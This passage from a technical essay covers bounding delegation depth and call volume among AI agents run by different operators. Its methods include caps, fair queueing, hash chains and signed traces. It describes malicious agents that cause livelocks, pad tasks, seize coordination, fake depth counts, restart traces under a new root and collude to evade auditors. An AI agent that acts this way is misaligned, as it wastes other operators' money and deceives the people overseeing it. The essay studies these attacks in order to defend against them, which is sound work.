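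D can also limit itself to k outgoing calls for each task it accepts. As with a depth counter, ordinary code should keep the count, not the model. Retries must count toward k. With k = 3 and up to two uncounted retries per call, D could send nine requests for one task.

LiteLLM's gateway can similarly cap model calls and spending per session, at 25 calls and $5 in its example. The gateway identifies a session by the trace ID the caller supplies, and a new ID starts a new allowance. D's code should therefore create the ID when it accepts a task and reuse it until the task ends. By default, the session counters also expire after an hour, so a longer task might get a second allowance. D still needs a cap per peer, because at $5 a task, C's sixty requests an hour could cost D $300 an hour.

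If k is 0, every chain that reaches D ends there, whatever depth C reports. An insurer's agent that calculates its own prices could work this way, but a travel agency's agent could not, because its job is to call other agents. Cloudflare suggested a related rule to Chen and colleagues, under which a CDN would refuse requests coming from one CDN and going to another. The researchers pointed out that this would require an accurate list of competitors' addresses, which is hard to maintain. The rule would also hurt customers who have good reasons for using two CDNs.

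### Remembering earlier requests

An agent can detect some loops by storing the identifier and a hash of the content of every request it accepts. If the same content comes back while the first request is still open, the agent returns an error and the loop ends. If the agent has already finished the work, it can return the stored answer with almost no computation.

Identifiers alone rarely help D detect a repeated request, since they change at every hop under A2A. A hash of the full text is also fragile, because it changes completely if C's model rewords "a car in Lisbon" as "car hire, Lisbon". D could instead hash the fields that determine its price, such as the dates, the place and the driver's age. Two customers may then produce the same hash by chance, so D should return its stored answer to a repeated request rather than refuse it.

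The memory can be small. At 2 requests a second, an hour of requests is 7,200 entries, which take up about 230 kilobytes at 32 bytes per hash. A loop that takes more than an hour per round would escape detection, but it could pass through D fewer than 25 times a day. The memory is mainly useful against accidents, since deliberate attacks are harder to catch when an attacker can change one of the fields on every round.

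### Sharing capacity between peers

If several peers together ask for more than D can do, D also has to decide whom to serve. *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) examines this problem in switches, the machines that forward packets between networks. A switch that handles packets in order of arrival gives the largest share to whoever sends the most. Each sender therefore does best by sending more, even though this makes the network worse for everyone. Nagle compared this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared pasture because each gains by using more of it.

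Nagle thought that voluntary restraint works in small groups but tends to break down as the group grows. Orders from an authority tend to fail when good behaviour is hard to define. He proposed changing the rules so that senders would benefit from behaving well, using a method now known as *fair queueing*. The switch keeps a separate queue for each sender and takes one packet from each in turn. A sender whose queue is empty misses that turn.

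Suppose D can handle ten requests a second. Nine peers each send one request a second, and C sends ninety. If D answers requests in order of arrival, C gets about 91% of D's capacity, and the other peers get answers to only about one request in ten. With fair queueing, D answers one request a second from each of the ten peers, so the nine get everything they asked for and C's other 89 requests a second wait or fail.

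C now gains nothing by flooding D. According to Nagle, a sender does best under fair queueing if it keeps exactly one packet waiting, because it then never misses a turn and its packets wait as little as possible. A sender that keeps more packets waiting only lengthens its own queue.

If C is the only peer active at night, fair queueing gives it all ten requests a second, while a token bucket holds it to its usual rate. Fair queueing is better suited to sharing a machine with limited capacity. An agent that pays for every model call may want both, since it pays for those calls even when the machine has spare capacity. Fair queueing should also measure turns by work instead of requests, because otherwise a peer with ten-minute tasks would get far more processing time than a peer with one-second tasks.

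D shouldn't let the queues grow very long. Nagle showed that a network of switches with unlimited storage can deliver nothing when overloaded. Packets wait at the first switch until they have almost expired. Those it does send have one unit of lifetime left, so the next switch reduces it to zero and discards them.

Agents with deadlines can end up in the same position. If B gives up on a request after 60 seconds and D's queue takes 59, C has about a second to use D's answer. D would spend its time producing answers that nobody can use. D would do better to refuse requests early, starting with the last one in the longest queue, which is the one Nagle would drop if a switch ran out of storage.

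### What the caps guarantee

Together, these limits put a ceiling on what D sends as well as on what it accepts. If D accepts r requests a second from all its peers together and makes at most k calls for each, it sends on average at most

k × r

calls a second. With r = 2 and k = 3, this is six calls a second. The bound follows from counting D's own actions, so no false depth can raise it.

D can exceed six calls in a particular second, because tasks it accepted earlier may all make their calls at once. If no task lasts longer than W seconds, the calls that D makes in a period of t seconds come from tasks it accepted during that period or in the W seconds before. D accepted at most b + r(t + W) of these, where b is now the capacity of a single bucket for all peers. It therefore makes at most

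k(b + r(t + W))

calls in the period. With b = 20 and tasks of up to ten minutes, the maximum for one minute is 4,020 calls, compared with an average of 360.

A cap on concurrent tasks improves this considerably. If D never has more than M tasks in progress, the calls can come only from those M tasks and the tasks it accepts during the period, so there can be at most k(M + b + rt) calls. With M = 60, this is 600 calls a minute. D can cut bursts further by applying another token bucket to its outgoing calls.

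The caps also protect D from the runaway trees that resets can produce. If C sent D all two million calls in the earlier example, D would still accept at most 1,820 in an hour under the per-peer bucket.

A loop may continue under these caps, but only at a limited rate. In the ring of three agents at five seconds a call, a request comes back to A every fifteen seconds. If A's bucket for C holds ten permits and gains one a minute, A refuses the fourteenth request, a little over three minutes after the first. Only one request was circulating, so the loop then ends unless C retries. If A delayed the request instead of refusing it, the loop would continue at one round a minute.

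With a higher limit of ten requests a minute, A would never refuse a request, and the loop would run 5,760 rounds a day. A rate cap can't distinguish a slow loop from ordinary business. If each round costs A two cents, a spending cap of $5 a day for C would end the loop after 250 rounds, or just over an hour. The cap would also shut out C's genuine customers until the next day.

To stop loops without refusing genuine users, Chen and colleagues proposed that an overloaded CDN answer suspicious requests with a redirect telling the sender to try again later. A browser follows it automatically, but the CDNs they tested passed it back to the caller, which ended the loop. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with their own implementation. However, the redirect doesn't help against dam flooding, in which most of the traffic is replies. It would also fail among agents if they retried automatically,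 as many probably would.

The bound on D's calls does not cover what D's peers do elsewhere. For example, an honest A can limit how often a request goes round the ring, but B could still send a hundred calls to other agents on every round. Each agent that applies the caps limits only its own contribution, but it can do so without waiting for its peers to agree on a common counter.

### One peer with many identities

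How well a per-peer cap works depends on D's ability to tell peers apart. C's operator could create *Sybil identities*, seemingly independent identities that one party controls. According to *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, N flows that each keep to a rate r and a bucket b are together limited only to a rate Nr and a bucket Nb. With fifty identities, C could send D up to 91,000 requests in an hour instead of 1,820.

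MuleSoft lets a gateway operator choose what counts as a separate caller, and its examples include an authenticated user, a ClientId header and the X-Forwarded-For header. A caller can usually write anything in a header, so it can get a new allowance by changing a few characters unless another component checks or replaces the value. Identifying callers by authenticated user is safer.

Fair queueing has the same weakness. If C competes with nine honest peers and all of them are busy, C gets a tenth of D's capacity with one identity. With fifty identities, it gets 50 of 59 shares, about 85%. Nagle recognised that a malicious host could use false addresses to impersonate many others, but he treated this as a separate security problem and did not try to solve it.

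In their work on CDNs, Chen and colleagues wrote that an attacker who plans well enough can evade any form of rate limiting by spreading the traffic over different addresses and bogus customer accounts. They still recommended rate limiting because it makes attacks much more laborious.

D's operator can limit the damage with a total cap across all peers, which stays the same however many identities C creates. This protects D's budget, but C's identities could still crowd out honest peers. It is better to put all unknown peers into one small shared allowance and give separate allowances only to peers that D's operator knows. Fifty new identities then compete with one another and with honest newcomers, but not with known peers. How well this works depends on how hard it is to become a known peer.

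### Honest peers that look like attackers

A busy intermediary can look just like an abuser. If C's rental company has a thousand customers who each want one quote an hour, C sends D a thousand requests an hour and exceeds a limit of 60 without doing anything wrong. Automated checks can also produce a lot of traffic. When Chen and colleagues set up a destination on Azure in China, Azure's servers sent it 106,764 requests in 36 hours, apparently to test whether it was available. The requests came from 69 addresses, so the rate counted against a limit would have been about 43 an hour if the limit applied to each address, but nearly 3,000 if it applied to Azure as a whole.

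Delays along the path cause another kind of false alarm. A might space its requests evenly, but C may pass them on all at once if it is held up for a minute. According to the textbook chapter, it is therefore generally fair to drop excess traffic only where it enters the network, since the original sender can't control what happens later. Wroclawski likewise warns that devices should not treat excess traffic as unusual or as a sign of error. They must try to forward it if they have resources to spare and can do so without harming other users. D could follow this by serving C's excess requests when it is otherwise idle, as long as C's spending cap allows it.

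An operator can also agree on a larger allowance with an intermediary it knows. C could then label each request with a customer number, and D could share C's allowance fairly between those numbers. D can't check the labels, but under the tighten-only rule it doesn't need to, because they only divide the allowance C already has. False labels would disadvantage only C's own customers.

### Using up somebody else's allowance

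An attacker can use D's limit for C to block C's other customers from getting insurance quotes. It sends C many requests that require quotes, and C passes them on until D starts refusing. D then also refuses the requests that C makes for its other customers.

Cloudflare limited simultaneous connections from each address and slowed down any address that exceeded the limit. It told Chen and colleagues that an attacker could push another CDN's addresses over the limit, which would harm every customer who used that CDN together with Cloudflare. The researchers suggested setting the limit for each customer account instead. Sullivan described a more drastic outcome, in which a loop sets off one provider's automatic defences and leads it to block another provider altogether.

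Something similar can happen inside one company if different kinds of work share a key. In API7's product, a caller that has used up its budget on language-model calls can't make A2A calls either, even though A2A calls cost nothing. An operator can avoid this by giving the two kinds of traffic separate keys.

C has to provide most of the protection for its customers. If C uses fair queueing between them before it calls D, an attacker with one account gets only one customer's share of C's allowance. Nagle expected fair queueing to work best where traffic enters a network, because a switch deeper inside receives packets from many places that have already passed through other switches. C is at such an entry point and can see its own customers, while D sees only C's key and whatever C chooses to tell it about them.

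## Can signatures make a claimed depth trustworthy?

D's own caps work whatever depth C reports, but D can't use them to learn how deep a request really is. A signature on the counter doesn't solve this, because C can sign a 1 as easily as a 3. D needs a record that C can extend but can't shorten. Engineers have built such records from hash chains, which make a count hard to lower, and from signed traces, in which every agent signs its own step.

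### A count that can rise but not fall

In an *ad hoc network*, wireless computers forward messages for one another without any fixed equipment. A computer that needs a route sends out a request, and each computer that passes it on adds one to the request's hop count. The computers prefer the route with the fewest hops, so an attacker who reports too few attracts other people's traffic and can read it or drop it. A dishonest agent has a similar reason to report too low a depth, since doing so gets it past a limit.

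*Secure Ad hoc On-Demand Distance Vector (SAODV) Routing* (Guerrero Zapata, 2005) protects the hop count with a *hash chain*, a series of values in which each is the hash of the one before. Anyone can compute the next value, but nobody can feasibly work back to the previous one. The computer that starts the request chooses a random secret s and a maximum hop count, Max. It applies the hash function h to s Max times, signs the result (the *top hash*) together with Max, and sends out s with a count of 0. Each forwarder applies h once to the value it received and adds one to the count. A receiver applies h the remaining Max − count times and drops the request if the result doesn't match the top hash.

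Suppose the app that Maria uses starts such a chain for her car order, with Max = 5. (h²(s) means h applied twice.)

| Request | Count | Value in the message | Times the receiver must still apply h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's app to A | 0 | s | 5 |
| A to B | 1 | h(s) | 4 |
| B to C | 2 | h²(s) | 3 |
| C to D | 3 | h³(s) | 2 |

Every row leads to the same top hash, h⁵(s). A request at depth 5 would carry the top hash, and no valid value exists for depth 6, so the signed Max also works as a depth limit.

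C receives h²(s) and can't invert h to recover h(s), which it would need to report a depth of 1. It can report a depth above 3 by applying h more times, but this doesn't get it any extra work from D. The chain itself therefore enforces the tighten-only rule.

C can still understate the depth by one. If it forwards h²(s) unchanged with a count of 2, D applies h three more times, gets the top hash and accepts. C then passes a limit of 2 even though the true depth is 3. Guerrero Zapata knew about this weakness but did not consider it a big threat, because attackers in a wireless network can exploit it only if they are close to the shortest path, and that path keeps changing. These restrictions don't apply to C, because B chose it for the job.

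Each dishonest agent can hide only its own hop, as long as it handles the task once and gets no help from other agents. If a chain contains m such agents, a limit of L allows at most L + m hops.

The problem is worse in loops. Suppose a task passes from A to B to C and back to A. It returns as h³(s) with a count of 3, but A still has the original s and can send B h(s) with a count of 1 again. That value is valid, so unless B and C remember the task, they accept it every round and the loop runs forever, just as it would with an unprotected counter.

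*Efficient Security Mechanisms for Routing Protocols* (Hu, Perrig and Johnson, 2003) gives a good reason not to worry too much about this case. If a loop passes through the attacker, each round has the same effect as a new packet that the attacker sends through the other routers, and the attacker could flood the network that way without a loop. Hu, Perrig and Johnson therefore try to prevent only loops that exclude the attacker, where a single packet can keep circulating without further effort from the attacker. The same reasoning applies to agents. A could have sent B a new request every fifteen seconds anyway, and B's cap for A limits both kinds of traffic equally.

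SAODV needs a signature for every route request. *SEAD* (Hu, Johnson and Perrig, 2003) avoids signatures, which are a thousand to ten thousand times slower than hashes on devices with weak processors. In SEAD, computers regularly announce their distances to one another, and one long hash chain serves for many rounds of announcements. In the paper's example, a computer makes a chain of sixteen values, v15 down to v0, in which each value is the hash of the one before. It publishes v0 and uses five values per round. In the first round, v5 stands for distance 0, v4 for distance 1, and so on. In the next round, v10 stands for distance 0. Receivers prefer the newer round, so an old value with a low distance soon becomes useless, although an attacker can still reuse a value within the same round.

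Hu and colleagues claim protection only against attackers who don't coordinate. If agent X receives a request at depth 1 and its accomplice Y receives it at depth 4, X can privately send h(s) to Y, which can then report a depth of 1.

The designers of these chains knew that a forwarder could leave the count unchanged, and Hu and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, the hash tree chain, that forces each router to raise the distance. SAODV never became a standard. Guerrero Zapata last updated the draft in September 2006, and it later expired. AI agents can use a more direct solution, in which each agent signs its own step. A call to a language model takes seconds, so a few signatures add little delay by comparison, and they also show which agent took each step.

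### What one malicious agent can do to a team

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a signed trace for agents run by different operators. They first measured the damage one malicious agent can do without the trace, using AgentNet, a system in which each agent does the part of a task it can and passes the rest to one other agent. The last agent sends the result to the user.

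Teams of four agents solved problems from HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve a problem alone. After a training phase on 20 other problems, the researchers tested each attack on 20 problems, with five attempts at each, and picked the malicious agent at random. Without an attacker, gpt-6.1-sol, a proprietary model, averaged 2.91 hops, about 24,000 input tokens and 45 seconds per problem. Four of the attacks were meant to waste time and money. The table shows how many times higher each figure was in the runs where the malicious agent received the task.

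| What the malicious agent did | Hops | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the task to the least capable agent | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Kept sending work out and getting it back (*livelock*) | 12.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Padded the task with unnecessary text | 1.4 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Made itself the coordinator of all work | 12.3 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

The livelock raised the average to about 36 hops. A livelock does not end on its own, so this figure probably depends on what stopped the runs. With the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, the livelock multiplied hops by 9.8 and input tokens by 2.3.

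A user could easily overlook such an attack. The gpt-6.1-sol teams still got 82% of answers right under the livelock, compared with 91% without an attacker, so most users would receive a correct answer, but whoever pays for the run would be charged more. A depth limit would have cut short the two attacks with 12.3 times the hops. It would have done almost nothing about the padding, which used the most tokens, so D needs a cap on tokens even if it can trust every claimed depth.

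### A signature for every step

Under the protocol that Laws and colleagues propose, every message contains

- the task's identifier, a timestamp and a step number
- the deadline and the list of agents allowed to work on the task
- the sender and the receiver
- the result of this step and the work that remains
- the hash of the previous message.

The sender signs all of this and forwards it with the earlier messages. In the car order, Maria signs message 0 to A, A signs message 1 to B, B signs message 2 to C, and C signs message 3 to D. D receives all four, and the number on the last one is the depth of the request.

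D then makes several checks before it starts work. Message 0 must carry a valid signature from the user, and the identifier, deadline and list of agents must still be the ones the user signed. C and D must both be on the list, and the last message must name C as the sender and D as the receiver. The deadline must be in the future, the timestamp must be plausible, and the step number must match the message's position in the trace. Finally, D looks in its *replay record*, where it stores the task identifier and step number of every message it has accepted. If the new message's pair is already there, D refuses the message.

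Operators can choose between two ways of checking the remaining signatures. With *sender verification*, D checks only the user's signature and C's. With *full-trace verification*, D checks every signature and every hash that links one message to the next. Only full-trace verification helps D check the claimed depth. Under sender verification, C could delete B's message and renumber its own, and D would not find out until somebody audited the trace.

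Laws and colleagues found that both methods took negligible time compared with the language model's work, and they recommend full-trace verification as the default, although the number of checks grows faster than the chain. In a chain of 36 messages, the receivers check 1 + 2 + … + 36 = 666 signatures in total. Even at a millisecond each, these checks would take two thirds of a second, while the average problem in the tests took 45 seconds without any attack.

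Privacy is a more serious problem, because D sees Maria's original request, the name of every agent before it and the result of every step. A travel agency that would reset a counter to hide how many suppliers it uses is very unlikely to show an insurer the whole list.

### Closing a gap in the receiver's checks

C may try to report a depth of 1 by throwing away the messages from A and B. It keeps Maria's message 0 and writes a new message 1 to D that includes the hash of message 0. Both signatures are valid, the hash is correct, and the step number matches the position in the trace.

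Only the addresses in the trace are wrong. Maria addressed message 0 to A, but C sent the next message. D can detect this by comparing the receiver of each message with the sender of the next. Laws and colleagues list this comparison among the checks an auditor makes after the task, but not among those for the receiving agent. D's developers should add it, since D already holds the trace and the comparison takes almost no extra work.

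With this check, C can no longer hide its own hop, as it could with a hash chain. To send a message 2, C would have to attach it to message 1, but A addressed that message to B, and C can attach its message only to one it received itself. C can still open a new task in its own name, with no history, but it can't shorten the trace within Maria's task without another agent's help.

Two cooperating agents can remove a third from the trace. To help C, A can sign another message 1 and address it to C. C then continues the trace from that message, and D receives a valid trace with a depth of 2 that omits B. Laws and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that malicious agents do not collude.

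### What the proofs cover

Laws and colleagues prove several properties of the protocol, on the usual assumption that nobody can forge signatures or find two messages with the same hash.

The paper's main theorem shows that nobody can feasibly forge an honest agent's message, or change which message it appears to follow, in a trace that passes the audit. For example, if B is honest, C can't change what came before B without breaking the link in B's message. The theorem does not cover what a dishonest agent writes about itself, so C can still sign a false result.

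A second theorem covers a *fork*, in which an agent issues two different continuations from the same point of a task. Suppose C sends one message 3 to D and a different message 3 to another insurer, E. An honest agent accepts each step of a task only once and therefore signs only one message 3, so anyone who holds both messages can prove that C is dishonest.

Getting hold of both traces is difficult. If both branches finish, Maria receives two results for one task and can give both traces to the auditor. If one branch disappears, the auditor can ask every agent on the list for the traces it has seen, and E, if honest, will hand over its copy. A fork that reaches an honest agent is therefore detected, but only after that agent has received the message and perhaps done the work. The protocol detects forks but does not prevent them, which Laws and colleagues describe as a fundamental difficulty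 in systems without a central authority.

They also consider failures that the auditor can't attribute to a single agent. If C rejects a message from B because of an invalid signature, the auditor can't tell whether B sent a bad message or C is making a false accusation, so it blames both. If a task misses its deadline, the auditor finds the last hand-over in the longest valid trace and blames the two agents involved. At least one of them must be malicious, according to the theorem. This seems too harsh for ordinary business, because it assumes that delivery is reliable and honest agents always respond in time. An insurer whose server crashes would count as malicious. With a reputation scheme, blame would gradually concentrate on agents that keep appearing in such pairs.

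Several other assumptions matter for an open market of agents. Users have to be honest, everyone needs access to a directory that correctly links keys to identities, and everyone has to trust the auditor. Maria would also have to list every agent allowed to work on her order before work starts, but she has dealt only with A's operator and has probably never heard of D. The list suits companies that have already agreed to work together better than it suits a chain that forms as it goes along.

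### How well the auditor finds the culprit

A livelock breaks none of the protocol's rules, because every hand-over has a valid signature and a step number one higher than the last. To detect a livelock, Laws and colleagues give a language model the trace of what each agent received, did and passed on, together with a running hop count and the total duration. The model then labels one agent as malicious.

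Across thirteen kinds of attack, the defence achieved a recall of 98% and a precision of 83%. Recall is the share of cases in which the malicious agent was among those blamed. Precision also accounts for how many agents were blamed, so a case counts as half if the auditor blames the culprit and one innocent agent. Nearly all the lost precision comes from four attacks that altered signed content, including the padding and the self-appointed coordinator. Receivers detected these while the task was running, but the protocol always blames both agents at a broken link. The language model found the culprit in every livelock and in 92% of cases where an agent kept choosing the least capable colleague.

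The model's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. Across a selection of seven attacks, the same model identified the culprit in 64% of cases with a prompt designed to find ordinary mistakes, and in 96% with the prompt that Laws and colleagues wrote to find an adversary. In a team of four, a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time.

These figures don't show how often the auditor would accuse an innocent agent in a normal task. Every trace in the test contained an attack, and the prompt stated that exactly one agent was an adversary and required the model to name one even without clear evidence. On a trace with no attack, the auditor would therefore always accuse an innocent agent. Laws and colleagues intend it for use when the user already suspects a problem. An operator should not run it on every task and penalise whichever agent it names.

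The audit also comes too late to save money. It takes about three seconds but starts after the task has ended, when the honest agents have already paid for their 36 hops.

### Adding a hop limit

Maria's signature covers a deadline and a list of agents, but the protocol has no field for a maximum number of hops. The deadline is a poor substitute. In the livelock tests, a hop took about three seconds, so a one-hour deadline would permit about 1,200 hops.

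A signed limit would be easy to add. Maria could sign a number H next to the deadline in message 0, and each receiver could compare it with message 0 in the same way. The limit could also be part of an authorization token. Honest agents would then refuse any work beyond step H. With H = 10, the livelock would have ended after ten steps, and normal tasks, which take three hops, would have stayed well under the limit.

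H limits the number of steps, which is not quite the same as depth. A performs step 1 after receiving message 0, so D, at depth 3, performs step 4. The car order therefore needs H = 4 if D sends its result straight to Maria. If the result travels back through C, B and A, each of them performs another step, and the order needs H = 7.

An honest but careless user might sign H = 1,000, so D should apply H only where it is lower than D's own maximum.

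In a task without forks, the agents perform at most H steps in total. Forks can raise this number, but only up to a point. An honest agent accepts at most one message with a given task identifier and step number. If it also refuses any step above H, it accepts only messages numbered 0 to H − 1 and performs at most H steps. For n honest agents, the total is therefore at most

n × H

steps per task. Laws and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows directly from their result on replays. With ten honest agents and H = 6, it is 60 steps.

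The bound is slightly too high. Maria addresses message 0 only to A, so no other honest agent can perform step 1. All n agents can use the remaining H − 1 step numbers, so there are at most n(H − 1) + 1 steps, or 51 in the example. A dishonest agent could come close to this limit by sending every honest agent a separate message for each step number. It could even raise the step number between these messages by handing the task to itself.

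The bound holds even if all the dishonest agents cooperate, and it does not need the auditor, because each honest agent relies only on its own record and the user's signature. D will never spend more than H steps on Maria's order, however many agents conspire to send it work in her name. The bound does not limit the size of a step, so a padded task could still make each step require a lot of work.

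### When a task branches

So far, each agent has passed the work to only one other agent. In practice, C would probably want to ask D and E for quotes at the same time and pick the cheaper one. The sequential protocol treats this as a fork, so the two messages would count as proof of cheating even though C was honest and only comparing prices.

Laws and colleagues therefore describe an extension for tasks with parallel branches. Each message in this version lists the senders and hashes of the messages it depends on, instead of a step number, so an agent can also combine the results of several branches. D can still work out its depth by following the longest path of references back to message 0, so a depth limit still works if D checks all the earlier signatures.

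The bound of nH does not hold in the branching version, because it depends on the step numbers. In the sequential version, D can refuse another message 3 for the same task. In the branching version, C may have good reasons to send D two requests at the same depth, perhaps one for theft insurance and one for accident insurance. But a dishonest C could send a thousand, all with valid signatures and the same correct depth. If D makes two calls for each request, the next agents receive two thousand.

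D could store the hash of each message instead of a step number, but this would only catch exact copies. C could change the timestamp to get a new hash. The proof against forks would also fail, because two different messages from the same point would no longer show that C did anything wrong.

Honest agents can restore a bound by counting requests per task. If each accepts at most q requests with the same task identifier, n honest agents perform at most

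n × q

steps, whatever shape the task takes. The sequential protocol contains such a cap without calling it one, because an agent that accepts each number only once can't accept more than H messages. In the branching version, operators have to choose q themselves. With q = 5, ten honest agents would perform at most 50 steps, but a customer who needs six quotes from D would have to start another task.

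### A test of signed delegation in A2A

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests related protections in software that uses A2A. In its invented healthcare example, a client's reimbursement request passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The insurer needs to know that the hospital sent the request and that the patient's side authorised it.

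Their prototype therefore protects the two separately. Each agent signs its own request to the next one, and a record of the authorization travels along the whole path. This record contains a hash of what the patient's agent authorized, the path of agents, an expiry time and a *nonce*, a number that may be used only once. The record's nonce stops a newly signed request from reusing an old authorization. Each request also has its own nonce, which stops anyone from sending the same request twice. The researchers added all this through A2A's extensions and metadata, without changing the core protocol.

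The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. It stopped a false sender, altered text and metadata, and changes to the amount, the beneficiary, the coverage, the treatment or the permitted action. It also rejected an unexpected agent in the path, a wrong destination, an expired authorization, and repeated use of a request or an authorization.

In an isolated test of the path check, Donno and colleagues added the right to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital. The software accepted the change because it checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but did not compare the permissions from one hop to the next. They stress that an outsider without the key to the record could not have carried out this attack against the whole system.

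A hop limit can fail in the same way. If every agent may write a limit into its own message, C can raise the limit from 4 to 40 and sign the result, and the signature will still be valid. To detect this, D must compare each limit with the one in the previous message, or with the limit that Maria signed in message 0.

In another experiment, several companies shared a key. The prototype protected the authorization record with an *HMAC*, a checksum that requires the same secret key to create and to verify. The hospital, which needed the key to do its job, raised the maximum payment from 120 euros to 9,000, computed a new checksum and signed its request with its own genuine key. The insurer's agent accepted everything, because the checksum proved only that somebody with the shared key had produced the record. A shared key would be just as weak for depth, since every agent able to check the path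 could also rewrite it. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature along the whole chain, having each agent sign its own hop, or using credentials that an intermediary can only narrow.

The full set of protections had low overhead, with a median of 5.11 milliseconds of local processing and an increase in message size from 513 to 3,870 bytes. These measurements exclude the network. The path always had the same four participants, who knew it in advance, so the insurer could compare it with the path it expected. D has no expected path for Maria's order, so the test does not show how well such a check would work when agents assemble the chain as they go.

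The prototype also kept its records of used nonces in a single program's memory, so a restart erased them. The tests did not cover two copies arriving at once or several servers sharing the work. The bound of nH depends on an honest agent never accepting the same step twice. If D runs on ten servers with separate records, a dishonest peer could get each server to perform the same step, and D would do up to ten times the work that the bound allows. D's operator has to give the servers a shared record, save it to disk and keep each entry until the task's deadline has passed.

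## Why can a dishonest peer still start the count again?

Full-trace verification stops C from shortening the history of Maria's order, but C can start a new history instead, which is the *new-root problem*. Suppose the agents share a depth limit of 10, and C receives a task at depth 9. An honest C could pass it on once more, and D would then have to finish the work alone. A dishonest C instead copies the content into a new message 0, signs it as the user who wants the work, and sends it to D. D receives a valid trace with a depth of 0, so the work can travel another ten hops.

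### Why D can't see the difference

The case against D rests on four claims:

- A valid trace proves only that the listed steps took place.
- Nothing comes before message 0 in a trace, so a signature on it proves nothing about earlier causes.
- D can't see what C has received.
- C could have sent exactly the same message for reasons of its own.

If all four are true, two different histories lead to the same message. In one, C is passing on Maria's order, and in the other, the rental company wants the quote for itself. Any test that D applies to the message must give the same result in both cases. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi et al., 2019) describes this as the standard way to show that an agent doesn't know of an event. The method is to remove the event from the history and check that the agent would notice nothing.

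The claim about the listed steps slightly overstates how reliable the trace is, because two cooperating agents can sign a hand-over that never happened. Even if every listed hand-over did happen, the trace gives D only a minimum depth, and D needs a maximum depth to accept a request safely.

The claim about message 0 depends on who may sign one. Laws and colleagues assume that users are honest, so the problem does not arise if C's operator can never be a user. But a rental company has good reasons to start tasks, such as insuring its own cars, and an insurer that refused those tasks would lose business.

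D could ask other agents what C has received. An honest B would confirm that it sent C an order for a car in Lisbon. But D has no reason to know that B exists, and B's answer wouldn't show whether C's request for a quote came from that order, since C may also have wanted a quote of its own.

The weakest claim is that C could have sent the same message, because that depends on the content. A request that names Maria as the driver looks odd if the rental company says it is asking for itself. C can leave out her name while it collects quotes, though probably not when D issues the policy. Even then, D learns only that there is a customer and can't tell how many agents are between her and C.

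C can do all of this alone. It would need an accomplice only if somebody kept a reliable record of what C receives. In that case, C could send the text privately to a friendly company's agent, which has no record of Maria's order and can present the text to D as new.

### The impossibility proof

Computer scientists have studied the more general question of whether one event in a network could have influenced another. In 1978 Leslie Lamport defined a relation called *happened before*. Event A happened before event B if the same machine carried out A and then B, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from A to B.

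Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025), in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, asked whether an honest machine can work out this relation when some machines are *Byzantine*, or able to misbehave in any way. Their model has a fixed set of machines that can all send messages to each other. The system is *asynchronous*, so there is no upper limit on how long a message takes or how much slower one machine runs than another. Byzantine machines can lie about their histories and work together, but they can't impersonate other machines or create new ones.

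An algorithm collects the histories of all the machines and decides which events happened before a given event at an honest machine. It can miss a real link (a false negative) or accept one that doesn't exist (a false positive). Misra and Kshemkalyani prove that no algorithm can guarantee a correct result if even one machine is Byzantine. The part of the proof that matters for D is short:

1. B sends a message to C, and C receives it.
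2. C then sends a message to D, so B's message happened before D's receipt.
3. C reports that B's message never arrived, or that it arrived after C had written to D.
4. Only C observed the order of these two events, and B can't refute the report because a message may take any length of time.
5. The collected history therefore lacks the link between B and D.

Misra and Kshemkalyani also argue that the whole problem is unsolvable, using a result about *consensus*, the task of getting all honest machines to agree on one value. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one machine may crash. They argue that an algorithm able to reconstruct the true history would have to identify the Byzantine machines. The honest machines could then reach consensus by adopting the value of the lowest-numbered honest machine, which would contradict the result. The argument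 that the algorithm must identify the Byzantine machines is fairly informal, but the five steps above establish the new-root problem without it.

### Forging a cause and denying one

A dishonest agent can claim a causal link that doesn't exist (forgery) or hide one that does (denial). Michael Reiter and Li Gong named both dangers in the title of their 1993 paper, *Preventing Denial and Forgery of Causal Relationships in Distributed Systems*. Cryptography helps much more against forgery than against denial.

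Misra and Kshemkalyani have the machines encrypt their messages and send them to everyone by *reliable broadcast*, which ensures that either all honest machines accept a message or none do. If fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine, nobody can then invent a delivery, though a Byzantine sender can still deliver nonsense. False negatives remain possible, and chains of hashes don't prevent them either, because C can compute valid hashes over a history that leaves out B's message or puts it in the wrong place.

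This is a problem for depth limits, because C gains by denying a cause. Forging one usually makes a request look deeper than it is, so D does less work for C. Protection against forgery still has some value, because C can't start the count again under Maria's signature. It has to act in its own name, so D knows whom to charge.

### Two ways around the proof, and their price

*Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2023) proved that the problem can be solved in a *synchronous* system, where message delays and differences in speed have known upper limits. A longer paper, *Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2024), gives two algorithms.

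One algorithm replaces every machine with 3t + 1 copies, of which at most t may be Byzantine. Other machines accept a message only if at least t + 1 copies send identical versions of it, so the dishonest copies cannot invent or hide an event. With t = 1, each agent needs four copies, and one message between two agents becomes 4 × 4 = 16 messages. The algorithm also works in *partially synchronous* systems, which have periods of reliable timing.

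Running four copies of C wouldn't help against a dishonest company, because C's operator would run all four and could make them all lie. For the copies to help, other companies would have to run some of them, and the honest copies would have to produce identical output from identical input, which is hard to ensure with a language model.

The other algorithm uses encryption instead of copies. Each message goes encrypted to all machines, which can open it only by combining partial keys after every machine has recorded it. C therefore can't read B's message early and pretend that its own came first. If at most f machines are Byzantine, each message takes f + 2 rounds of communication. Misra and Kshemkalyani have to assume that the machines never communicate outside the system. Without this assumption, Byzantine machines can again hide links, though they still can't forge them.

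| Setting | Can a dishonest machine forge a link? | Can it deny one? |
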